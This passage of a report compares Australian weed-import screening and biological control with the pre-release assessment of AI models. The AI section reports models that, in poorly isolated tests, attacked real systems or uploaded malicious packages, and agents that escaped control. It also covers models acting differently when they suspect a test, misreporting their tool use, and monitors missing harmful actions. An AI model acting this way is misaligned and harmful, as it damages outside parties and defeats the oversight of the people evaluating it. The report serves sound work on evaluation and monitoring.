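Even if the figures of 90% and 70% are right, the chance that a rejected plant would become a weed also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of proposed plants that would become invaders.

Suppose importers propose 1,000 plants. The table assumes that the system rejects 90% of invaders and accepts 70% of harmless plants.

| | 2% are invaders | 10% are invaders |
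|---|---|---|
| Invaders | 20 | 100 |
| Invaders rejected | 18 | 90 |
| Harmless plants | 980 | 900 |
| Harmless plants accepted | 686 | 630 |
| Harmless plants not accepted | 294 | 270 |
| Invaders as a share of plants stopped | 18 of 312 (6%) | 90 of 360 (25%) |

At a base rate of 2%, the screen stops about 16 harmless plants for each invader. Of the species used to calibrate it, 77% were weeds. With the same questions and error rates, 91% of the plants stopped from that group would be weeds, solely because weeds made up far more of it.

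For any base rate b, the share of stopped plants that are invaders is

0.9b ÷ [0.9b + 0.3(1 − b)]

If 2% of the plants assessed would become weeds, the system would have to accept about 98% of harmless plants, instead of 70%, for half of the plants it rejects to be actual weeds.

Not all of the 294 harmless plants are refused for good, because some go to further evaluation and may be admitted later. In the original calibration, the system rejected only 7% of non-weeds outright. At that rate, it would reject about 69 of the 980 harmless plants outright and hold the remaining 225 of the 294 for evaluation. Invaders would then make up 18 of 87 outright rejections, or 21%. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different tests, but an outright rejection is clearly stronger evidence that a plant is invasive than being held for evaluation.

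Acceptance is more informative than rejection. At most two of the 688 accepted plants would be invaders, so an accepted plant has at most a 0.3% chance of being one, compared with 2% before screening.

Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of such a screen. If 2% of plants are weeds, a regulator who accepted every plant would be right 98% of the time but stop no weeds. The Australian system would stop 18 of the 20 weeds, although it would be right only about 70% of the time.

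The base rate also affects how to read claims about the system's achievements. The Invasive Species Council, an Australian campaign group, says the 1997 reform kept out about 1,500 potential new invaders. If that figure includes every plant the system stopped, about 90 would have become invaders at a base rate of 2%, or about 375 at 10%.

### How costly does a weed have to be?

Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune raised the base-rate problem in their 1999 paper *When to ignore advice*. According to Lonsdale's later summary, they recommended using decision theory to decide whether to act on such weak predictions. The answer depends on how the harm from letting in a weed compares with the loss from excluding a useful plant. They considered 2% the likely base rate, but published estimates ranged from 0.01% to 17%.

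To see what this implies, let C be the cost of admitting one invader and V the value lost by keeping out one harmless plant. At a base rate of 2%, screening 1,000 plants avoids a cost of 18C but loses up to 294V. It is better than admitting everything if

18C > 294V, or C > 16V

A very high C has a different implication, because it could justify banning all new plants. Compared with a total ban, screening gains 686V from accepted harmless plants and costs up to 2C from missed invaders. It is therefore better than a ban as long as C is below 343V. Repeating the calculation for other base rates gives:

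| Base rate | Better than admitting everything if C is above | Better than a total ban if C is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3,333V | about 70,000V |
| 2% | 16V | 343V |
| 10% | 3V | 63V |
| 17% | 1.6V | 34V |

The case for screening ornamentals looks strong at a base rate of 2%. One more garden shrub is probably worth little when nurseries already sell many similar ones, while a serious weed can cost farmers and land managers money every year. Most screening would be hard to justify if the base rate were 0.01%. The right rate also depends on the type of plant, and the 17% estimate comes from pasture species in northern Australia.

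#### Turning scores into probabilities

Treating all stopped plants alike hides large differences between them. *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness*, by Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung, converted each score into a probability that the plant is a weed. The system's developer and one of its main critics worked on the paper together. It corrected for the high proportion of weeds in the calibration data and allowed for uncertainty about the base rate.

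If the most likely base rate is 2%, a plant that scores 1 has about a 2% chance of being a weed, and one that scores 5 has about a 6.4% chance, though the second figure could be anywhere from zero to 26%. Plants that score above the rejection threshold are considerably more likely to be weeds.

These probabilities imply a cost ratio. Refusing a plant with probability p of being a weed makes sense if

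C ÷ V > (1 − p) ÷ p

C must be at least 49 times V for a plant that scores 1, and about 15 times V for one that scores 5. Australia keeps out both plants unless further evaluation clears them, so its policy makes sense only if weeds are very costly compared with the value of new plants. Caley and colleagues similarly describe the system's outcomes as "consistent with a high expected cost of mistakenly introducing a weed".

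The score is not designed for this comparison. Daehler and Virtue point out in *Likelihood and consequences* that it does not separate a plant's chance of spreading from the damage it would do. A plant likely to become a minor nuisance could get the same score as one with a small chance of ruining a forest.

#### Does the screening pay for itself?

Keller, Lodge and Finnoff (2007), in *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits*, found that Australia's system produced a net benefit under all the assumptions they considered reasonable, even though they accepted that a screen would exclude many harmless plants for each invader it caught. They looked at periods from 10 to 500 years because invasive species are rarely eradicated and so cause damage for a long time.

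Screening can lose money at first because a nursery can profit from a new plant almost immediately, while a weed may take years to spread. Suppose, with invented figures, that each harmless plant is worth $10,000 a year and that each invader does no damage for ten years, then costs $1 million a year. Screening the 1,000 plants at a base rate of 2% loses up to $2.9 million a year from the start but saves $18 million a year from year 11, so it breaks even in about year 12. If each invader costs only $200,000 a year, it breaks even in about year 55. Giving less weight to future costs, as economists usually do, would delay both dates.

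Keller and colleagues say they used low estimates of weed damage and high estimates of the value of ornamental plants, so the true benefit should be larger than their estimate. This is a sensible test of their conclusion, but it is less reassuring for new crop or pasture plants, which could be worth far more than ornamentals. *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* cites an economic analysis that found the system profitable within a decade and estimated savings of up to A$1.8 billion over 50 years.

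The result also depends on the error rates. *New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs* (2006), a news account of the research, reports that the system is nearly 90% accurate. If that rate applied to harmless plants as well as invaders, the system would stop only 98 harmless plants in the 2% example, and C would need to be just over five times V. With Gordon's figure of 70%, C has to be 16 times V.

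#### Hulme's doubts

Hulme (2012), in *Weed risk assessment*, is much more sceptical, arguing that invasions are too complex to predict well, that expert judgement is prone to bias, and that the usual accuracy is too low when so few imported plants become invasive, even after considering costs and benefits. Improved questionnaires might still predict no better than asking whether a plant has invaded elsewhere and suits the climate.

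Hulme would put more effort into planning for several possible futures, finding new weeds early and controlling them. Weeds are relatively easy to survey, and many spend a long time in the wild before they spread widely. This approach would also help with foreign plants already in the country, which import screening cannot keep out.

Keller and colleagues asked whether screening is worth having, whereas Hulme also asked whether a simpler screen or early control would be a better use of the money. A detailed questionnaire could be better than no screen but add little to two questions about history and climate. The pine study and the five-variable model make that plausible, but a fair comparison would test the short and long versions on the same plants, using a realistic base rate.

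Relying on early control seems riskier than screening. Someone has to find the plant, recognise the danger and pay for its removal before it spreads, and this may have to happen many times. Lodge, Simonin and colleagues (2016), in *Risk analysis and bioeconomics of invasive species*, conclude that prevention has the greatest long-term net benefit. Hulme's argument is more convincing as a case for funding early control alongside screening, especially since the questionnaire did not predict how far naturalised pines would spread.

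### The present rules

The Biosecurity Act 2015 replaced Australia's old quarantine law in June 2016, but the weed risk assessment continued unchanged. According to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Weed risk assessments frequently asked questions*, a second scientist reviews every assessment. The government pays for the assessments, so no fee discourages importers from applying.

A plant in the middle band appears in the import database as "not permitted entry due to insufficient information". The department tells the importer which information is missing. The importer can supply it and request a reassessment, or put the plant through a further stage called post-entry evaluation. An importer with little money or interest may give up, so a temporary refusal could easily become permanent.

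Assessors are not allowed to consider a plant's economic benefits. The department says this follows from Australia's obligations under the international plant health treaty. As a result, nobody weighs C against V for an individual plant, whereas New Zealand's regulator does so for a biological control agent. The thresholds of 1 and 6 apply equally to a drought-resistant pasture grass and to another garden shrub.

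Hawaii also uses the questionnaire, but compliance is voluntary. Plant Pono, the website that publishes the assessments, describes them as a free background check for people choosing plants. USDA adopted a different system that is better at recognising non-invaders, according to *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator*. When few of the plants assessed would become invasive, that kind of improvement greatly reduces the number of harmless plants stopped.

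Australia's rules are much weaker for plants that have already arrived. Its treaty obligations prevent it from banning imports of a weed that is already present unless the authorities are trying to eradicate or contain it, or have listed it as noxious. The Invasive Species Council says that these plants do not undergo federal risk assessment, and that people can introduce them to new areas unless a state has banned them.

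## Assessing AI models before release

An importer can't bring a new plant into Australia until a government scientist has assessed it. AI companies mostly test their own models and decide for themselves when to release them. Outside evaluators examine some models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models and fine their developers, but it does not issue release permits.

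There is only limited, recent evidence on whether pre-deployment assessments predict what models do in use. The most useful sources are a forecasting study by OpenAI, a laboratory trial with novices, and several investigations of models that harmed outsiders during testing.

### System cards and capability thresholds

When leading developers release a new model, they publish a system card describing how they tested it and what they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers breaches of its usage policy, the safety of letting the models operate a computer, and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task to score well without doing it properly. It also includes an alignment assessment, a search for behaviour the developer did not intend. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*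 (2026), the company still publishes a card with each release and adds a broader risk report every three to six months.

Some safeguards depend on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised stronger protection. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude 4 You* quotes Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of such safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They made it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, and aimed to limit its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them as a precaution, before confirming that the model had crossed the threshold.

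A capability threshold is like a rule based on no-choice tests because it depends on what a model can do rather than what it usually does. But a regulator applying a strict no-choice rule rejects an insect that fails, whereas a developer whose model crosses the threshold can add safeguards and still release it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also released some models to selected partners first, slowed other releases and paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

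Outside testers include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and METR, an independent evaluator. After the incidents described below, Anthropic agreed to give METR access to transcripts and to let employees share confidential information with it, initially for eight weeks. This access is unusually broad, but it depends on Anthropic's agreement.

### European powers since August 2026

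The European Union has a stronger legal basis for outside assessment. The European Commission's *Article 92* page says its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model, one suited to many tasks, to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. The office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A draft of the detailed rules also mentioned model weights and the infrastructure hosting the model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

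The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission can demand documents, order measures to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the Commission described technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and planned to continue or intensify them after August.

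The main difference from biological control is that APHIS has to approve an insect before anyone releases it, while a developer can release a general-purpose model in Europe without waiting for a Commission evaluation. The Commission's powers may still influence developers before release, since a fine of 3% of turnover would be large for a leading AI company.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not cover the recent cases in which OpenAI's systems misbehaved. OpenAI has promised a voluntary reporting framework, but Johnston wants legislators to expand the laws.

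### Harm during testing

Biologists quarantine a candidate insect because they do not yet know whether it is safe. AI developers have the same reason to isolate a model during tests, but several tests in 2026 were poorly isolated.

Most of the cases below came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated computer network. As is standard in such tests, the testers had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic includes in its released products.

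| Model and tester | Internet access | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, outside partner | On by mistake | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it |
| Claude Opus 4.7, outside partner | On by mistake | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's |
| Internal research model, outside partner | On by mistake | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised that the system was real |
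| Early Claude Opus 4.6, outside partner | On by mistake | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort the task |
| Claude Mythos 5, UK AISI | On deliberately | Took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs |

In the first four cases, the model's instructions said that it had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. In the fifth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute allowed internet access as standard practice and has since changed that practice.

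OpenAI had a similar failure in July, when its AI agents escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the incident in August.

Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. The immediate failure was therefore in containment, and a more accurate test of the model would not have corrected it. But the incidents also showed how the models behave when isolation fails. An insect's escape from quarantine would reveal much less about its host range, at least until its descendants had spread.

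Testing an AI model can also be riskier than ordinary use, because evaluators remove safeguards to find out what the underlying model can do. This differs from biological control, where an insect is no more dangerous in quarantine than after release.

Anthropic has since tightened its containment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to leave a test environment, blocks them before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The company now also sets requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. In October it reported more unintended actions, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and considered their impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for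 its internal evaluations.

### Forecasts compared with real use

OpenAI has done the closest AI equivalent of comparing host tests with field surveys. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, then measured how often it did.

Researchers took real conversations with the previous model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model. The study covered four versions of GPT-5 and about 1.3 million conversations.

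The researchers finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Their forecasts for earlier versions were retrospective.

Among all types of misbehaviour whose real frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused problems before, covers only prohibited content. On the prohibited content types, the usual test was right 54% of the time, little better than chance, while the simulation was right 92% of the time.

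Predicting the exact rate of misbehavior was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. That assumption is often accurate, but it cannot predict a change. The simulation beat it for eight of the 11 types of misbehavior whose rates changed substantially, but for only three of the nine whose rates did not.

The worst miss involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers express an error as the larger rate divided by the smaller. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, so the error was

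35.2 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 21

They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They suspect the main cause was generating the simulated replies with a different software pipeline from the one that handled real conversations, a mismatch they have since fixed. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had reproduced the real environment perfectly.

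This is the best evidence that a pre-release test can predict ordinary behaviour, but it comes from the developer. The study of forecasts left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and OpenAI's coding product. The chats it covered are very different from the long, independent tasks in which the serious incidents occurred.

#### Novices in a biology laboratory

Leading AI models outperform experts on some written biology tests, which raises the concern that they could help untrained people do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use AI models and the internet, while the other half could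 use only the internet.

| Completed the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the completion rate, but the two groups' rates did not differ significantly. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests overestimate how much models help novices, who may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

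The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its result might suggest. So few people finished that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI also got further through most of the intermediate steps. An analysis of all the tasks together estimated a 1.4-fold benefit, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models dated from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best available. The trial is a good reason to check written tests against practical ones, but not a good reason to assume that a current model would give novices as little help.

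#### What the audits of Mythos 5 missed

Anthropic's alignment tests did not warn it that Mythos 5 would behave as it did in the software-repository incident. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the two main problems, which were recklessness in pursuing a task and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. In the global audit of weed agents, this would count as a predictable attack whose extent was unpredictable.

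After the incident, Anthropic simulated it and related situations. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs of the capture-the-flag version, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The new test therefore distinguishes the model that caused the worst incident from its successors. But it shows only that researchers can detect a problem once they know what to look for, as did the PRONTI tool's ranking of insects that a wasp was already known to attack.

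### Six lessons from biological control

Neither these AI documents nor the biocontrol studies compare model assessment with biological control. The six lessons below are therefore this report's own argument, which specialists in the two fields have not examined.

#### Ask what was left off the test list

Nearly all the unpredicted attacks in the global audit of weed agents were on untested plants. The Mythos 5 incident was similar, because Anthropic's tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic is now adding impossible tasks, tasks with thousands of steps, and situations with several AI agents.

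A system card could list the important situations that the developer did not test and explain why. Outside experts could then look for gaps before release, as the US Technical Advisory Group does when it comments on a list of test plants.

Choosing what to add to the test list is much harder for AI. Wapshere's method selects plants using their family tree, but situations have no such tree. Two exercises each gave Mythos 5 a task with no honest solution. It behaved harmfully in 82% of runs of the first, a simulated cyber exercise, but never attacked the target in the second, a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident. A tester who had run only the second would have badly underestimated how often the model behaved harmfully in the first.

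Sampling real conversations, as OpenAI did, avoids the need for a list, but it can easily miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a sample of a million is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

A 95% chance would take about 30 million conversations. Even then, old conversations can't include uses that become possible only with the new model.

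#### Separate what a model can do from what it does in use

The starthistle weevil developed on safflower only in confinement. The novice trial found a similar gap between the models' scores on written tests and the help people got from them. A system card should therefore report a model's abilities separately from its usual behaviour, and estimate how often dangerous situations will arise.

Anthropic's figure of 82% covers only part of the risk. A rough estimate of the number of harmful actions is

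tasks × share of tasks with the dangerous conditions × chance of harm under those conditions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give a model 10 million tasks a month and one in 100,000 has the dangerous conditions. A model that acts harmfully in 82% of such tasks would do so in 82 of the 100 tasks with those conditions. If only one task in 10 million has them, the expected number of harmful cases is below one a month. Anthropic does not know the real share. The 82% is probably too high for ordinary use, because Anthropic's automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour.

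This distinction is less reassuring for deliberate misuse. Nobody works to make a weevil eat safflower, but some people will try to make a model do harm, and they may get better at it over time. A model's capability is often the safer guide to that risk, so a capability threshold makes sense even if most users would never come near it. Typical behaviour matters more for accidents in ordinary work.

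#### Test the conditions of use

New Zealand's broom seed beetle passed a choice test that did not match conditions in the field. AI tests can also create conditions that rarely occur in use, and models can often distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but also about 5% of real conversations. The rate for their simulated conversations was no more than 2.6 times the rate for real ones.

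A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. Upstox reports that Claude Opus 4.6 generally followed safety expectations more closely when it suspected a test, though Anthropic did not think this had hidden important problems. Mythos 5 acted harmfully in Anthropic's simulations only when its written reasoning described at least part of the situation as fake. Testers therefore can't correct for recognition just by assuming that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured rate.

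A cage also changes how an insect behaves, but the insect does not work out why it is there, as an AI model might. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) raises a further doubt, about what deliberately constructed scenarios can prove. It describes one in which Claude disobeyed a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive to report a safety problem.

Making tests of an AI model more realistic conflicts with containing it. Biologists can run an open-field test fairly safely in an insect's native range, because the insect already lives there. An unreleased model has no equivalent of a native range, and giving it access to real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

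Simulated tools are a partial answer. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate real software's responses in coding tasks. When the simulator had access to the original records, code and read-only services, an AI judge mistook simulated responses for real ones 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. Without that access, the rate was 11.6%. The first result is promising, but a person or a newer model might detect differences that the AI judge missed.

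Clearer instructions would make tests safer but possibly less realistic. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the October report (2026), Anthropic thinks stating the limits of each task might have prevented some of the failures, but people give models vague tasks every day. It would make sense to test models with both clear and vague instructions and report how the results differ.

#### Assess the version released

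New Zealand released some gorse pod moths from a population that researchers had not tested. A released AI model can also differ from the tested version because of further training, new instructions from the developer, or different tools and safeguards.

Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 shows why testing the right version is necessary but may not be enough. Only one version had trained on exercises that rewarded it for stopping when a task was legitimately blocked. Employees found the version without this training much more usable. Its alignment scores were slightly worse, but within the usual variation between training runs, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake. It had tested the version it released, but the tests were too imprecise to show whether the small difference in scores mattered.

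Retesting every change would also be expensive. The tamarisk beetles took around a decade to adapt their breeding to the south, whereas OpenAI released the four versions of GPT-5 that Williams and colleagues studied within about seven months. In many categories, misbehaviour rates varied more while one version was in use than between that version and the next, partly because OpenAI changed the model's instructions during that time.

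A workable rule might require a short set of tests after every change and a full assessment after changes to training, tools or safeguards. The short set would need to cover behaviours that small changes have affected before. Developers would still have to decide which changes are large enough for the full assessment, and commercial pressure could lead them to classify too many as minor.

#### Calibrate thresholds on outcomes

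New Zealand's threshold came from 38 comparisons of test scores with field results. Williams and colleagues did something similar for OpenAI's difficult prompts. Using earlier GPT-5 models, they fitted a line for each type of prohibited content:

log(real rate) = a + b × log(failure rate on the test)

They then used the line to turn GPT-5.4's test results into forecasts. The simulation was more accurate than these forecasts for six of the nine types. The lines were fitted to at most three earlier releases, which is even less data than New Zealand's threshold was based on.

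Developers could publish such forecasts in each system card and report the errors later. Fixing a forecast in advance would also make it harder to claim afterwards that a failure had been predictable, which was a problem in the global audit of weed agents. Outsiders can do some of this forecasting without a company's private data. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations from 2023 and 2024, their estimates of misbehaviour rates were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations.

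Calibration is of little use for the most serious risks. A developer can count thousands of minor deceptions, but should set a biological threshold without waiting for AI-assisted epidemics to calibrate it against. Regulators of biological control had a milder form of the same problem, because New Zealand's records contained no serious attack on a native plant. For rare disasters, developers have to rely on related outcomes, such as the results of the novice trial, and add a margin for error. They should also say that these thresholds rest mainly on judgement.

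#### Fund systematic monitoring after release

New Zealand's recorded rate of non-target attack is probably high because the country surveys for it, and a low number of reported AI incidents may likewise mean only that nobody has looked for them.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The company later found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The broader search is much stronger evidence that there were no further cases, though it covered testing and training rather than customers' use.

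SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's AI agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

Public records of AI incidents are still weak. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) is an entry in an international incident database, with an AI-generated summary based on press coverage. The summary describes breaches at other companies but also says that no AI agents left OpenAI's network, and the two claims are hard to reconcile. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an AI agent used, and give them to investigators on request.

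METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* concludes that routine monitoring could catch every case on its list, because none of the AI agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. However, an agent that did either would be less likely to appear on the list. Anthropic also found that one of its monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the software-repository incident when the monitor could read the model's reasoning, compared with about 50% when it could not.

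False alarms are another practical problem. As with Australia's weed screen, which stops many harmless plants, real cases are rare, so even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Calculator hacking occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 conversations. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other conversations would produce about 100 false alarms for those 35 real cases, so people or a second monitor would have to check the flagged conversations.

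Money may be less of an obstacle here than in biological control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers already has records of its use, whereas biologists have to go out and find the damaged plants. The main obstacles are privacy, access and the company's incentive to keep quiet. Anthropic has let outside partners use its analysis tool to study patterns in real Claude conversations, after trying their questions on public data. The company helped set up the studies and reviewed them for legal risk, but it says it did not favour questions that would make it look good. Independent monitoring would need similar access without the developer's permission, and the Commission's new powers might eventually provide some of that access.

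### Where the comparison fails

Biological control calls for caution largely because nobody can recall an insect once it is established. Some AI models can't be recalled either, but a developer can switch off a hosted model or add new safeguards to it. Withdrawing a model limits the harm from a mistaken approval, although it doesn't undo harm already done and depends on someone noticing the problem.

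Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't get every copy back. Users can retrain the model, and the download does not include safeguards that ran separately on the developer's servers. The model can also spread to countries that would have refused it, as the cactus moth did. An unchanged copy is easier to predict than an insect in one respect, because it does not evolve, but people may soon give it tools and tasks that did not exist when the developer tested it.

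A conditional release like New Zealand's, with controls and an expiry date, therefore suits a hosted model better than an insect. A developer could offer a hosted model to a small group, compare its behaviour with published forecasts, and widen access only if the forecasts prove accurate. If it also intends to release the weights, it can do so last, after collecting evidence from real use, which a biologist can't get before releasing an insect. That evidence would still be a poor guide to what people might do with the weights once the safeguards were gone, so the developer would also need to test the model without them in a properly isolated environment.
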